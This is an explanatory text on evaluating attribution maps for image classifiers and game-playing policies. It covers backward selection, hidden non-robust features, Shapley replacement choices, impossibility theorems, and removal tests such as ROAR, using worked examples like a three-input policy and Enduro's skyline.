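The relabelling experiment adds something to each image, whereas Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, only removed pixels. Their results more directly resemble a random-looking attribution map. Their method, backward selection, masks each remaining pixel in turn to find the one whose removal least lowers the network's confidence in its predicted class. It permanently removes that pixel and repeats the search until none are left. Pixels removed later rank higher. For a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, this takes about 525,000 runs of the network.

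A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps a classifier's confidence above a threshold when all other pixels are masked. At a threshold of 99 percent, the average subset covered less than 5 percent of the image, and the pixels were mostly isolated dots. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier is highly confident in a class based on pixels that mean nothing to a person.

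They then kept the top 5 percent of pixels (about 51) in every CIFAR-10 image and set the rest to zero. The table shows test accuracy for three networks that were standard at the time. The last two columns are for new networks of the same design, which they trained and tested only on sparse images.

| Network | Full images | Its own 5% subsets | New network, same subsets | New network, random 5% |
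|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of the sparse images got 19.2 percent right on average, and their accuracy rose as more pixels were restored. Neither they nor the original networks had trained on sparse images, so comparing the two is fair. Comparing the people with the new networks is less fair, because those networks had a whole training set of sparse images to learn from.

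A faster version of the method gave equally strange results on ImageNet's larger photographs. The sufficient pixels lay in the sky for pictures of traffic lights and street signs, and traced the plate and the table for a pizza. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on 10 percent of the pixels, and these reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with about 77 percent for the original network on full images.

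An adversarially trained network also had sufficient subsets that looked like nonsense, so robust training alone may not be enough to make a model's evidence readable. However, the method itself produced one oddity. ResNet20's pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how the algorithm breaks ties between equally unimportant pixels.

### Why one network's pixels fail on another

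Other networks that have already finished training misclassify most of the subsets. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8 percent accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random start, classified the same subsets with 25.8 percent accuracy. ResNet20 got 29.2 percent and VGG16 got 27.5 percent. Yet new networks of every design learned to classify the subsets almost perfectly.

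These results are compatible because they measure different things. A trained network does well on another network's pixels only if it already relies on similar ones, whereas a new network does well if the sparse images contain anything that correlates with the class, because it can learn to use it during training. Carter and colleagues inferred that CIFAR-10 contains many separate patterns, each sufficient on its own, and that a network's random initial weights influence which of them it uses. If so, two equally accurate policies could have quite different attribution maps that are both faithful.

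This answer fits poorly with the other evidence. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that one alteration fools many networks because the networks learn similar non-robust features. By the standard that Crawford and colleagues apply to alterations, a pattern that barely affects other copies of the network looks more like a quirk than a shared property of the data. The success of the new networks is then the only reason to think that the subsets contain real patterns, so it matters how those networks succeed.

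### Do the chosen positions give the answer away?

The first network's predictions determine which pixels are kept, in the test images as well as the training images. If the selection tends to keep pixels near the top left whenever the network predicts "frog", a new network could learn that dots at the top left mean "frog". It could then infer the first network's prediction from the shape of the mask, without using the pixels' colours. The choice of 51 positions out of 1,024 can encode nearly 300 bits, easily enough to identify one of ten classes, which takes fewer than four.

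As a precaution, Carter and colleagues ran the selection for the class that the network predicted, not the true class, so a misclassified image would not reveal its correct label. But the selection can still leak the prediction, which is right about 95 percent of the time.

This gives reason to doubt their comparison of network designs, which they offered as evidence that the patterns do not depend on one model. Each row below uses the subsets that one network chose.

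| Pixels chosen by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (92.5% on them) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 (94.8%) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 (93.3%) | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Accuracy depends mainly on which network chose the pixels and very little on which network learned from them. A new ResNet20 scored 94.9 percent on the pixels ResNet18 chose, although the same design reaches only 92.5 percent on complete images. It is hard to see how a network could do better with a twentieth of the picture unless the selection had added information. The new networks seem to recover the first network's predictions, including its mistakes.

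The networks could classify the images from the remaining pixels' colours, their positions or both. None of the controls rules out the positions. Accuracy is about 50 percent on random subsets of 51 pixels, whose positions carry no information about the class, so this control leaves the rise to 95 percent unexplained. Changing the network design doesn't rule out the positions either, because they stay the same in the images whichever network is used. A direct control would keep the chosen positions and paint every remaining pixel the same colour. If a new network still beat chance, the mask would be giving away information about the class.

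The new networks also did badly on complete photographs. ResNet20 and ResNet18 scored about 21 percent and VGG16 about 42 percent. Carter and colleagues pointed out that full images are very unlike anything these networks were trained on, but a network that had learned to classify only from the masks would also do badly on them.

The leakage objection does not apply to the second column of the first Carter table, because the original networks never trained on masks. ResNet18 still gives the right answer when shown only 5 percent of the pixels. This is weaker evidence if a search could easily find 51 pixels that make the network confident in *any* class.

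### How many inputs a network accepts

In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, provided evidence that confidence is very easy to obtain. They considered all the images to which a network assigns a given class with more than 90 percent probability. To sample this region, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident. They then measured how many independent directions the samples vary in:

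participation ratio = (Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²

Here λ_j is the variance of the samples along direction j. The ratio is 1 if all variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it spreads equally over all directions of CIFAR-10 image space.

The ratio was about 3,060 for a network with 94.8 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the natural photographs in a class. Most of the samples the network confidently called "cat" looked like static. Salvatore and colleagues concluded that a class fills so much of image space that almost any image lies close to it, which would explain why tiny changes can fool the network. Among 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had class regions of lower dimension, and only the most resistant produced a few samples that people could recognise. Even these networks had an average ratio of about 250.

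The figure of 3,060 reflects how little the noise must change before the network becomes confident, not how many patterns the network uses on real photographs. Every sample begins as noise that already varies in all directions, so if a slight change is enough to make the network confident, the samples keep most of that variation.

Even so, the result weakens the claim that the sparse subsets show what the network used on the full image. If a slight adjustment can make the network confidently classify static as a cat, a search through half a million masked images might well find 51 pixels that keep the confidence high, whether or not the network relied on them in the full image. Running backward selection for a class that the network did not predict would help test this. If it found equally small subsets for that class, the original subsets would be poor evidence about the original decision.

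Salvatore and colleagues are also impatient with the idea that using hidden patterns is simply another way of seeing. They think accepting a network's reliance on these patterns means giving up on making machine vision resemble human vision. That is a judgement about what researchers should aim for, and it isn't evidence against the claim that today's networks use such patterns.

### Whether the hidden patterns are real

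Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether a pattern should be called useful if it helps with only one kind of training. They built versions of CIFAR-10 containing only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels but had the network match altered copies of the same image, fill in masked patches, or remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the same kind of training on complete images.

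In the worst of the four cases, the robust features kept 79 percent of the normal accuracy and the non-robust features 31 percent. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 67 and 13 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training objective. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs with the same objective but poorly between objectives.

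This limits what Ilyas and colleagues can claim about the data, but it doesn't undermine their claim about attribution. An attribution map should mark the features a classifier uses, even if those features would be useless to a network with a different objective.

The hidden patterns may also be more familiar than the maps suggest. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposed that many non-robust features are small pieces of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on relabelled images, as in the 2019 experiment, and tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would have scored at chance. With random targets, they scored 21 to 23 percent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 percent. In the stricter version, where visible content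 points to the wrong class, they scored only 11 to 14 percent on CIFAR-10 but 22 to 24 percent on a nine-class ImageNet. The effect is real but small, so it might explain a few bright dots on a cat's face but does little to explain weight on an empty sky.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner offers a different description in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The paper argues that the debate wrongly assumes everything is either signal or noise, when artifacts are neither. A lens flare in a photograph predicts where the light source is, so it isn't noise, but the camera produces it and it isn't part of the scene. While living in Germany, Buckner had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest on sunny days. The shimmering pattern predicted the forest perfectly, but nobody would call it a property of the forest.

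Similarly, a network's own processing might turn some harmless statistical property of an image into an internal pattern that happens to predict the class. Buckner's artifacts would arise inside the network each time it processes an image, unlike the checkerboards that Muzellec and colleagues found in gradients, which arise when someone computes the map. A network that relied on such an internal pattern would depend on the pixels that triggered it, and a map that marked those pixels would be correct.

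Buckner doesn't think a pattern's strangeness to people proves that it is an artifact. Many birds see real colour contrasts in plumage that most humans can't. One proposed test is whether very different learning methods find the same pattern. A second is whether intervening on the pattern changes anything else in the world. The results of Li and colleagues count against many non-robust features on the first test. The second test suits a policy especially well because a policy acts on its surroundings.

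### From classifiers to policies

The relabelling experiments show that photographs contain predictive patterns that people can't see and classifiers can learn, even when the visible content doesn't match the label. They don't measure how much an ordinary classifier depends on those patterns for any one image. They also don't use attribution maps, so they can't show whether the bright specks in a particular map mark a hidden pattern, a bug or a by-product of pooling.

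The gap is wider for policies. If hidden patterns are specific to a training objective, a policy trained on rewards may use different patterns from a classifier trained on labels, or far fewer. Crawford and colleagues' check may also work less well for policies, because it relies on repeated training runs producing similar networks. They warn that this assumption can fail when performance varies a lot between runs, as it often does in reinforcement learning.

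The relabelling experiment would be simple to adapt to a game. A researcher could record frames, alter each one slightly until the policy prefers a different action, and train a new network to predict that action from the altered frame. If the new network matched the original policy's actions on unaltered frames more often than chance, the game would contain non-robust features that predict the policy's actions.

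A smaller experiment could test the mountains in Enduro. An experimenter could crop the strip of skyline out of many recorded frames and train a network to predict from the strip alone whether the policy steered left or right. The strip has the same position in every frame, so the network can't use its position to predict the action. If the network does no better on new races than guessing the most common action, a hidden pattern in the skyline is an unlikely explanation for the weight on the mountains. If it does better, the skyline contains a usable pattern, but the policy may still be steering by the road.

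## The view that dependence is relative to a chosen change of input

Suppose the skyline in Enduro does predict the bend in the road. Whether the policy steers by the mountains then depends on what it would do if they were different. An experimenter could blur them, paste in the mountains from another moment of the race, or shift them by the few pixels that go with a sharper bend. The policy might react to only one of these changes. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) start from the premise that it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output without specifying what the input should be instead.

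### A policy with three inputs

Take a policy that reads three numbers between 0 and 1, called a, b and c, and goes right when the score

f = 2a + 10(b − c) − 1

is positive. Otherwise it goes left. In every state the policy ever meets, b equals c. They could be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels in a plain sky. With a = 0.8 and b = c = 0.7, the score is 1.6 + 0 − 1 = 0.6, so the policy goes right.

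The gradient is 2 for a, 10 for b and −10 for c. A gradient map would therefore show two bright sky pixels and a much dimmer a. Whether that is a fair picture depends on the change:

| Change | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | Right |
| Set b to 0 | −6.4 | Left |
| Set b and c to 0 | 0.6 | Right |
| Set a to 0 | −1 | Left |

The map describes the function correctly, since changing b alone flips the action, but it is irrelevant to play because b never changes alone. In every state that occurs, the score is 2a − 1, and the policy goes right whenever a is above 0.5.

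Neither explanation so far fits this case. The gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad has no jumps to average away. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros don't help either, since they give 1.6 to a, 7 to b and −7 to c. And the sky has no hidden pattern, because b − c is always 0 and can't predict anything.

### Different maps for the same play

The number 10 in the formula also doesn't affect play. Changing k in 2a + k(b − c) − 1 doesn't change the policy's action in any state that occurs. With k = 0 the gradient map marks only a, and with k = 1,000 it marks almost nothing but sky. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved more generally that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. They worried that people would accept an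 explanation as proof that a classifier is fair.

A large k can arise without manipulation. When plain gradient descent trains a linear policy, each update to the weights is a multiple of a training input. Since b equals c in all of those inputs, each update changes the weights of b and c by the same amount, and the gap between them stays the same. The 10 and the −10 could therefore be left over from the random initial weights.

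Retraining from a new random start would then give a different map. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved a related theorem, with the proof checked in the proof language Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and also put every pair of inputs in order. When two inputs are interchangeable, retraining reverses their order half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. That is reasonable for studying the data, but the average describes what training tends to produce rather than the particular policy someone is about to deploy.

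### Why robust networks have cleaner gradients

The same geometry may explain why adversarially trained networks have tidier gradient maps. The inputs that actually occur make up a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. In the example it is the plane where b = c. The gradient splits into a part along this plane and a part at right angles to it:

(2, 10, −10) = (2, 0, 0) + (0, 10, −10)

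Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface:

‖∇f − ∇_on f‖² / ‖∇f‖² = 200 / 204 ≈ 0.98

They proved that, for very small random noise, this share equals the average squared change in the output caused by the off-surface part of the noise, divided by the average squared change caused by all of the noise. So the less the off-surface part contributes to the change in output, the more the model's gradient lies along the surface.

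Robust training penalizes sensitivity equally in every direction, for example by adding λ‖∇f‖² to the training loss. Shrinking the weight on a makes the policy worse at its task, but shrinking k does not, so even a mild penalty drives k to 0 while a keeps most of its weight of 2. This is a standard result for linear models, and Srinivas and colleagues propose it as a hypothesis for deep networks, with experimental support.

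They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training, at many strengths, and estimated the surface of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. Then they added noise along the surface or at right angles to it and measured how much the output changed. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise at right angles to the surface. Stronger training reduced this sensitivity but left sensitivity to noise along the surface about the same. Past a certain strength, the networks stopped responding to realistic changes too, and accuracy fell steeply.

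Srinivas and colleagues scored how natural the gradients looked by comparing them with gradients derived from a diffusion model, an image generator trained on photographs. The similarity rose with robustness up to a moderate level of robustness, then declined. They acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the ideal classifier, but the peak is hard to explain if robust training merely smooths everything.

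This fills a gap left by BlockMNIST, where adversarial training removed the gradient from a block that contained no pattern. A faint change to that block produces a picture that never occurs, so the network could become insensitive to the block without losing accuracy. In a similar test, Srinivas and colleagues added a meaningless letter "A" to images of digits. An ordinary network already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

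Clean gradient maps also require part of the image to be unrelated to the task. If every region helps a little to predict the right answer, even the best possible classifier has nonzero gradients everywhere. This could easily happen in a game whose scenery changes from level to level.

### Marginal and conditional replacement

Shapley values force the choice of change into the open, because they require the model's output when some inputs are unknown, and something has to fill the gaps. Write S for the set of known inputs. Marginal replacement draws the unknown inputs from their overall distribution, whatever the known ones are:

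v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the known inputs:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional replacement agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, which they are not in the three-input policy. Suppose that a varies independently of b and that all three inputs average 0.5. For a linear model, marginal replacement gives each input a score equal to its weight times its distance from the average, so b scores 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2. Under conditional replacement, knowing b also fixes c, and the difference between b and c is always 0.

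| Input | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 2 | 0 |
| c | −2 | 0 |

Conditional replacement looks better here, but it can credit an input the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues give the example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always match. When both are 1, conditional replacement gives each of them 0.25, because knowing x₂ determines x₁. Marginal replacement gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

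Janzing and colleagues think this shows that marginal replacement is the right choice. The numbers fed into a program cause its output, regardless of how the things they describe are related in the world. Setting one number by hand doesn't alter the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. The drawback is that marginal replacement runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as b = 0.7 with c = 0.1.

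Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They first considered people who have been refused a bank loan and want to know what to change. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features both ways, and set the top-ranked features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly guaranteed, because for a linear score a feature's marginal value is the effect of setting that feature to its average.

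In their other, more informative case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to give weight to only one gene in a correlated group, so a ranking that is true to the model misses genes that affect the response. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40. But marginal replacement did about as well with a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional values took six hours.

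Someone who wants to know whether an Enduro policy depends on the mountains is in the applicant's position. Marginal replacement pastes in a skyline from a random moment of play, regardless of the current road. If the policy then steers differently, it depends on the skyline. Conditional replacement draws the skyline only from moments with the same road and the same cars. If the mountains always move with the bend, the replacement is almost identical to the original, so unchanged steering shows very little about whether the policy depends on them.

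### The impossibility theorems

Even after choosing a change, a person can't always read its effect from an attribution map. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines how the output changes when one input moves by up to δ from its present value. The theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP, the most common way of applying Shapley values to models.

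The theorems have two conditions. First, the baseline must put some weight on values more than δ from the input. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, whatever a model does within δ of the input, it can be piecewise linear with any slopes farther away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, every score is compatible with every local behaviour. To see why with one input, let x = 1, let the baseline be 0, and consider three models that equal x, 2 − x and 1 near x = 1. The first rises there, the second falls and the third stays flat, but all three equal 1 at x = 1. If each model is extended so that it equals 0 at the baseline, completeness requires a score of f(1) − f(0) = 1 for all three. Since the models already agree at x = 1, their value at 0 determines the score, even though 0 is far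 from the input the person was asking about.

Suppose the person uses the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Call the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model the specificity and the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one the sensitivity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, so no rule based on the score can guarantee more than guessing does.

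This result concerns the worst model in the class, and it doesn't show that the scores mislead for any particular trained network. It doesn't apply to linear models. Integrated gradients correctly indicate that raising b in the three-input policy raises the score, and the only problem is that b never rises alone. To go beyond the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, and found that the sign of a complete and linear score was wrong for at least a quarter of them.

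They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed single features by up to 10 percent of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which fits another of their proofs, that the gradient identifies sensitivity to a small enough change. On images, no method did much better than guessing, but single pixels are a hard case because changing one rarely changes the output much.

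Their remedy is to skip the map and query the model. Draw n random values of the input from the range of interest, run the model on each, and report dependence if the output ever moves by more than ε. Assume that the output can't change faster than L times the input. This test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

For a change of 5 percent in one pixel, an effect of 1 percent and L = 1, the bracket is 0.6, and five runs of the model detect the dependence 92 percent of the time. Detection takes far more runs when several pixels can change together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000 for a 90 percent chance of detection.

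Testing for dependence takes a lot of computation mostly because the change of input is left unspecified. Searching every way that ten pixels could vary is slow, but checking what the policy does when the skyline shifts two pixels to the left takes a single run.

### Faithfulness to a stated set of changes

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness leaves the changes to the input unstated. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build them in. An attribution is faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

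- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for the changed inputs, either by including them or by explicitly regularising the model for them.

By this definition, gradients usually fail on agreement, because people care about larger changes than the tiny ones gradients measure. Occlusion and SHAP usually fail on validity, because a grey patch or an arbitrary filler word is unlike anything in the training data. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by training their language model to fill in masked words, so that its training data includes masked inputs.

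For the three-input policy, the natural family contains changes to a and changes that move b and c together. The signed gradient then passes the test with a tolerance of zero. Setting b and c to 0 should change the score by 10 × (−0.7) + (−10) × (−0.7) = 0, and it does. But heatmaps usually show absolute values, so a viewer sees 2, 10 and 10 and can't tell that the two large weights cancel.

The validity condition is more debatable. It excludes setting b to 0 alone, which is right for understanding normal play. But if the inputs come from a camera and the pixel that supplies b fails and reads 0, the score drops to −6.4 and the policy turns left, whatever a is. A safety tester would want to know that because training never prepared the policy for it. The large weights on b and c are irrelevant only while b and c are equal, which something outside the policy has to guarantee.

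### Behaviour, outcome and predicted value

For a policy, the analyst must also choose which effect to measure. Beechey and colleagues' SVERL framework computes separate Shapley values for an agent's behaviour, its outcome and a prediction of that outcome.

The full version of their road-sign example has two junctions. At the first, where the two routes are equally long, the sign shows "right, 10 miles". At the second, it shows "left, 2 miles", and a right turn leads off the map. Each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. With conditional replacement, the direction on the sign gets these scores:

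| What the score explains | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimate of the return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the return is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns, so the direction scores 0 for outcome. Its score for prediction is negative because a sign pointing right shows that the vehicle is still far from its destination, and the estimate here is 8, below the average of 8.5 over the two junctions. At the second junction, a random turn would give an average return of 4 instead of 9, and the direction and the distance share the difference of 5.

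The direction's behaviour score is now 0.25, down from 0.5 when the vehicle ignored the distance. Conditional replacement gives the distance 0.25 as well, because "10 miles" is enough to identify the junction and therefore the turn. For a vehicle that reads only the direction, marginal replacement would restore the scores to 0.5 for the direction and 0 for the distance. Beechey and colleagues still mostly use conditional replacement. They argue that a policy's response to an impossible state, such as "right, 2 miles", has no clear meaning, and that neural networks seldom ignore an input completely, but they accept that the choice may depend on the user.

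Scores for outcome and prediction can differ even more. In one of their examples, an agent playing noughts and crosses has to block its opponent's winning line. The opponent's two squares get the highest scores for outcome, because an agent that didn't know about them might fail to block and lose. Every square scores 0 for prediction, because the agent and its opponent both play perfectly and every game ends in a draw, whatever the squares contain. A map of the value estimate would therefore be blank, even on the opponent's two squares.

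The calculation is impractical for pixels because the computation grows exponentially with the number of features. Beechey and colleagues describe a Minesweeper board of 16 squares, with about 175,000 states, as close to the limit for exact values. The distinction between behaviour and outcome still applies to any test of a policy. If shifting Enduro's mountains changes the steering in a few frames but not the number of cars passed, only the policy's behaviour depends on the mountains.

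### Whether this makes dependence arbitrary

Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That may seem to let a developer make any dependence disappear by choosing a convenient change of input. For example, the developer of the three-input policy could truthfully report that setting both sky pixels to 0 has no effect.

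People can choose which change to make and which effect to measure, but once they have, the answer is a fact about the policy that anyone can check by running it. Setting b alone to 0 gives −6.4 whether the developer or a critic runs the test. This doesn't conflict with the other result, and together the two describe the policy better than any single score for b could.

Some answers also hold for a wide range of changes. Setting a to anything below 0.5 makes the policy go left, whether b and c stay as they are or move together. If a program never reads an input, changing only that input cannot affect the output.

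The purpose of the test narrows the choice further. Someone who wants to know whether a policy will cope with new levels should use changes that new levels could bring. Someone worried about faulty sensors should break the inputs one at a time, and someone worried about sabotage should search for the worst change an attacker could make. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) argues that the preference for being "true to the model" reflects researchers' own values, and that studying a model apart from its setting is a poor way to judge its effects on real people. Since the choice of change isn't neutral either, testers have good reason to state the purpose and the change before running the test, so that nobody can pick the change after seeing the results.

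In practice, it is harder to tell which inputs can occur when there are thousands of pixels rather than three inputs, because nobody has a list of possible skylines. The easiest changes to make, such as painting over a region, often produce images that never occur in play. This is less of a problem with games than with photographs, because an experimenter can change the state of the game and let it draw a new frame.

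## Testing by removing the marked inputs

The most common test of an attribution map is to paint over the inputs it marks and run the model again, but either result can be misleading. For example, if a policy's map puts weight on a patch of sky and blanking that patch leaves the action probabilities unchanged, the weight looks like an artifact. If the policy suddenly brakes instead, the weight looks real.

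### Deletion, insertion and their counterparts for text

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, turned this test into a pair of scores to keep human judgement out of the evaluation. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road, and a map that correctly showed this would score worse if it were compared with a hand-drawn box around the car.

The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with the highest attribution, and records the probability of the original class after each step. The insertion test starts from an empty canvas and adds the pixels in the same order. For an input with d pixels, the scores are the average heights of the two curves:

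deletion = (1/d) Σ_k f(x without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/d) Σ_k f(the top k pixels alone)

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. For a policy, f would be the probability of the action it originally chose.

The missing inputs have to be replaced with something. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out a small blurred area from its surroundings. For insertion, they used a blurred copy of the image, because an oval region on a plain canvas can look like a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, but also notes that deletion tends to reward maps that pick out small areas sharply, while insertion tends to reward maps that are more spread out.

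For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues introduced two similar scores in a benchmark called *ERASER* (2019). If p is the probability of the model's original answer, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(marked words alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the policy's choice falls when the marked words are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept. Good explanations have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a policy turns right with probability 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.4 without the marked words and to 0.85 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.05. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, averaged each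 score across cases where 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words were marked.

### Removing pixels and retraining

When the probability drops, the removed pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply have failed on an image with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two explanations with a method called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with an attribution method and replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour. Then they trained new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measured their accuracy on the altered test images. Since the new networks were trained on images with replaced pixels, any loss of accuracy should come from lost information, so a larger loss indicates a better ranking.

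When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90 percent of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an existing ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.5 percent.

They then compared attribution methods with a random ranking on three large collections of photographs. Gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass) all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. These methods also did no better than an edge detector that has no access to the network. SmoothGrad didn't help. Only SquareGrad and VarGrad, which uses the variance of the noisy gradients where SmoothGrad uses their average, clearly beat the random ranking.

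*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients and two other methods, 70 percent of the pixels could be removed before a retrained network lost any accuracy.

Several things other than the quality of a map affect its ROAR score, so these results don't prove that a random-looking gradient map is no better than a random one.

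### What a blank patch does by itself

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many people skip it and blank out patches of the input to the existing network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested how this affects a ResNet-50 by blacking out 16-by-16 squares of ImageNet photographs. The predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which look somewhat like a picture with black squares on it. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, they were largely unrelated to its content.

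This can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues explained the ResNet-50's predictions with LIME, which switches patches off in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. They then removed the top patches from each of four rankings: the network's own explanation, one from a copy with a different random start, one from a different kind of network, and a random ranking. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. Anyone who had tested only the network's own explanation would have seen the predictions change and concluded that the explanation was right.

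Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so a tester can drop a patch from the computation without painting over it. Dropping patches in the order ranked by the transformer's own explanation changed its predictions fastest, and dropping them by the random ranking changed very few. Convolutional networks need a complete image, but they can learn to handle missing patches. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out at random, removing patches in the order ranked by its own explanation also changed its predictions fastest.

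Hase and colleagues find Hooker's argument for retraining incomplete. If replacing part of the input to a trained model changes its output, the replacement clearly caused the change, but they worry about what determines the size of the change. Suppose a language model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a tester explains its answers by replacing each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token. The random starting weights and the training settings largely determine that output, so explanations of two equally good versions of the model could give the same word different scores.

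Their remedy is to include masked inputs in training, with the same labels as the originals. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text datasets. A developer could do the same for a policy before releasing it, but an outside tester can't, because the extra training would produce a different policy.

### What a new model could use

ROAR also replaces the model being explained with a newly trained one. Suppose an Enduro policy steers entirely by the mountains, although the edges of the road show the bend just as well. If the mountains are removed from every frame, a new policy trained on those frames can learn to follow the road and drive equally well. ROAR would then give a poor rating to a map that marked the mountains, even though the original policy depended only on them. DiffROAR has the same limitation.

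Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model they evaluate is not the original, but argue that if its accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. Their own demonstration shows how much results for the two models can differ. They generated data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed the inputs in what they considered the worst order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed flat until they began removing the informative inputs. They concluded that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a bad ranking.

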